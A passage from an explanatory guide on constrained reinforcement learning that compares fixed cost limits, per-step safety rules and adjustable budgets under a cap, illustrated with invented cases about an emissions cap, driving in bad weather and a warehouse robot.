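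To choose for a particular system, a designer can train one extra policy for the strictest limit. If that policy collects clearly more reward than the budgeted policy at the same measured cost, supporting a range of budgets reduces reward, and the designer can decide whether the flexibility justifies the loss.

### Rules for every step

A "fixed limit" can be a limit on expected cost, which allows some harm as long as the average is low enough. It can also be a rule that no step may break, which allows no harm, and enforcing it requires looking ahead to later steps.

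A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a stationary lorry with no room to swerve, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes how earlier methods handle this. A function $h(s)$ is above 0 in forbidden states, and a state counts as safe only if

$$\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)\le 0,$$

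so that some policy can avoid every forbidden state from there on. The maximum over time makes this a rule for every step, whereas a budget limits the sum of the costs.

A fixed rule and a budgeted policy can work together. At each step, the system removes the actions that break the rule, and the policy chooses among the rest. The designer has to train the policy with the rule switched on and recalculate the lowest achievable cost. For example, if the rule forbids swerving onto the pavement, the only way past an obstacle may be through the oncoming lane, and a previously feasible budget may become infeasible.

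### An adjustable budget under a fixed cap

A fixed cap can also sit around the budget itself. Software outside the policy passes on

$$\beta=\min(\beta_{\text{requested}},\ \beta_{\text{cap}}),$$

so an operator can ask for more caution at any time but can never go above the cap. Only the people responsible for the cap should be able to change it, and the designer should not train the policy on budgets far above it. Then even a fault in the software can't call up behaviour that the network never learned.

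This cap limits the budget given to the policy. It won't stop the policy from exceeding that budget, so someone still has to measure the actual cost. When the cap limits the total cost of each run, the software also has to track the cost so far and stop the system while it can still do so safely.

### Which to choose

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The limit applies to the average and won't change | A single-limit method such as CSPO or SDLA |
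| Training has to take place around people | One strict limit, with a method whose guarantee covers training |
| There are two or three known levels | A separate policy for each |
| There are many levels, or they change often | A budgeted policy under a fixed cap |
| Nobody knows the right level yet, but it will then stay the same | A budgeted policy to measure the curve, then a single-limit policy for the chosen level |
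| The limit applies to the total of each run | A fixed cap, with the remaining amount as an input |
| No amount of the harm is acceptable | A rule outside the policy that checks every step |

The numbers in the following three cases are invented.

#### A legal emission cap

A power plant may legally emit up to 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. A policy trained to average 100 tonnes would exceed this fixed cap in about half of all years. If yearly emissions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, the plant has to aim for an average of about 88 tonnes to keep the chance of a violation in any year at 1%.

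A plant limited to 100 tonnes of emissions a year can aim closer to that limit if its policy takes the remaining allowance as an input. If the plant has emitted 60 tonnes by the end of June, the policy can plan for the remaining 40. Without that input, it would carry on as before and might finish the year at 110. The remaining allowance should be calculated directly from the emissions meter, and the operator shouldn't be able to edit it. Separate software should shut the plant down before the allowance runs out. If the law also limits emissions at every moment, that limit needs its own rule.

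#### Driving in changing weather

A fixed limit for each type of weather already makes a car drive more carefully in the rain if the cost measures the chance of a collision and the policy can observe the weather. Bad weather alone is therefore not a reason to use an adjustable budget.

An adjustable budget is needed when the cost is only a stand-in for harm, such as time spent in the oncoming lane while overtaking. Suppose each second in that lane is three times as dangerous in rain as on a dry road, and ten times as dangerous in fog. If the danger is to stay the same, a budget of 0.09 on a dry road has to fall to 0.03 in rain and 0.009 in fog. One budgeted policy, with budgets capped at 0.09, can cover dry roads and rain. The budget for fog is probably too small for a learned policy to follow reliably, so a separate rule should forbid overtaking in fog. If the weather sensor fails, the car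 should assume fog.

With only three types of weather, the company could train a separate policy for each. A budgeted policy makes more sense if the company also wants to vary the budget with traffic, daylight and road surface.

#### A harm with no acceptable budget

Suppose a warehouse robot must never enter an area while someone is working there. Setting the budget to 0 does not guarantee this, because a learned policy relies on an estimate of the cost, and that estimate can be too low, as it was for BFTQ.

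Testing can't rule out such errors either. After 3,000 runs without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the robot enters an occupied area in at most 0.1% of runs. A thousand robots that each make 100 runs a day could still enter occupied areas 100 times a day.

The company should instead install a barrier sensor that cuts the robot's power while the robot still has enough distance to stop. The sensor can fail too, so the engineers must decide what failure rate is tolerable and build in backups to meet it. A budgeted policy can still control lesser harms, such as damage to parcels when the robot hurries.
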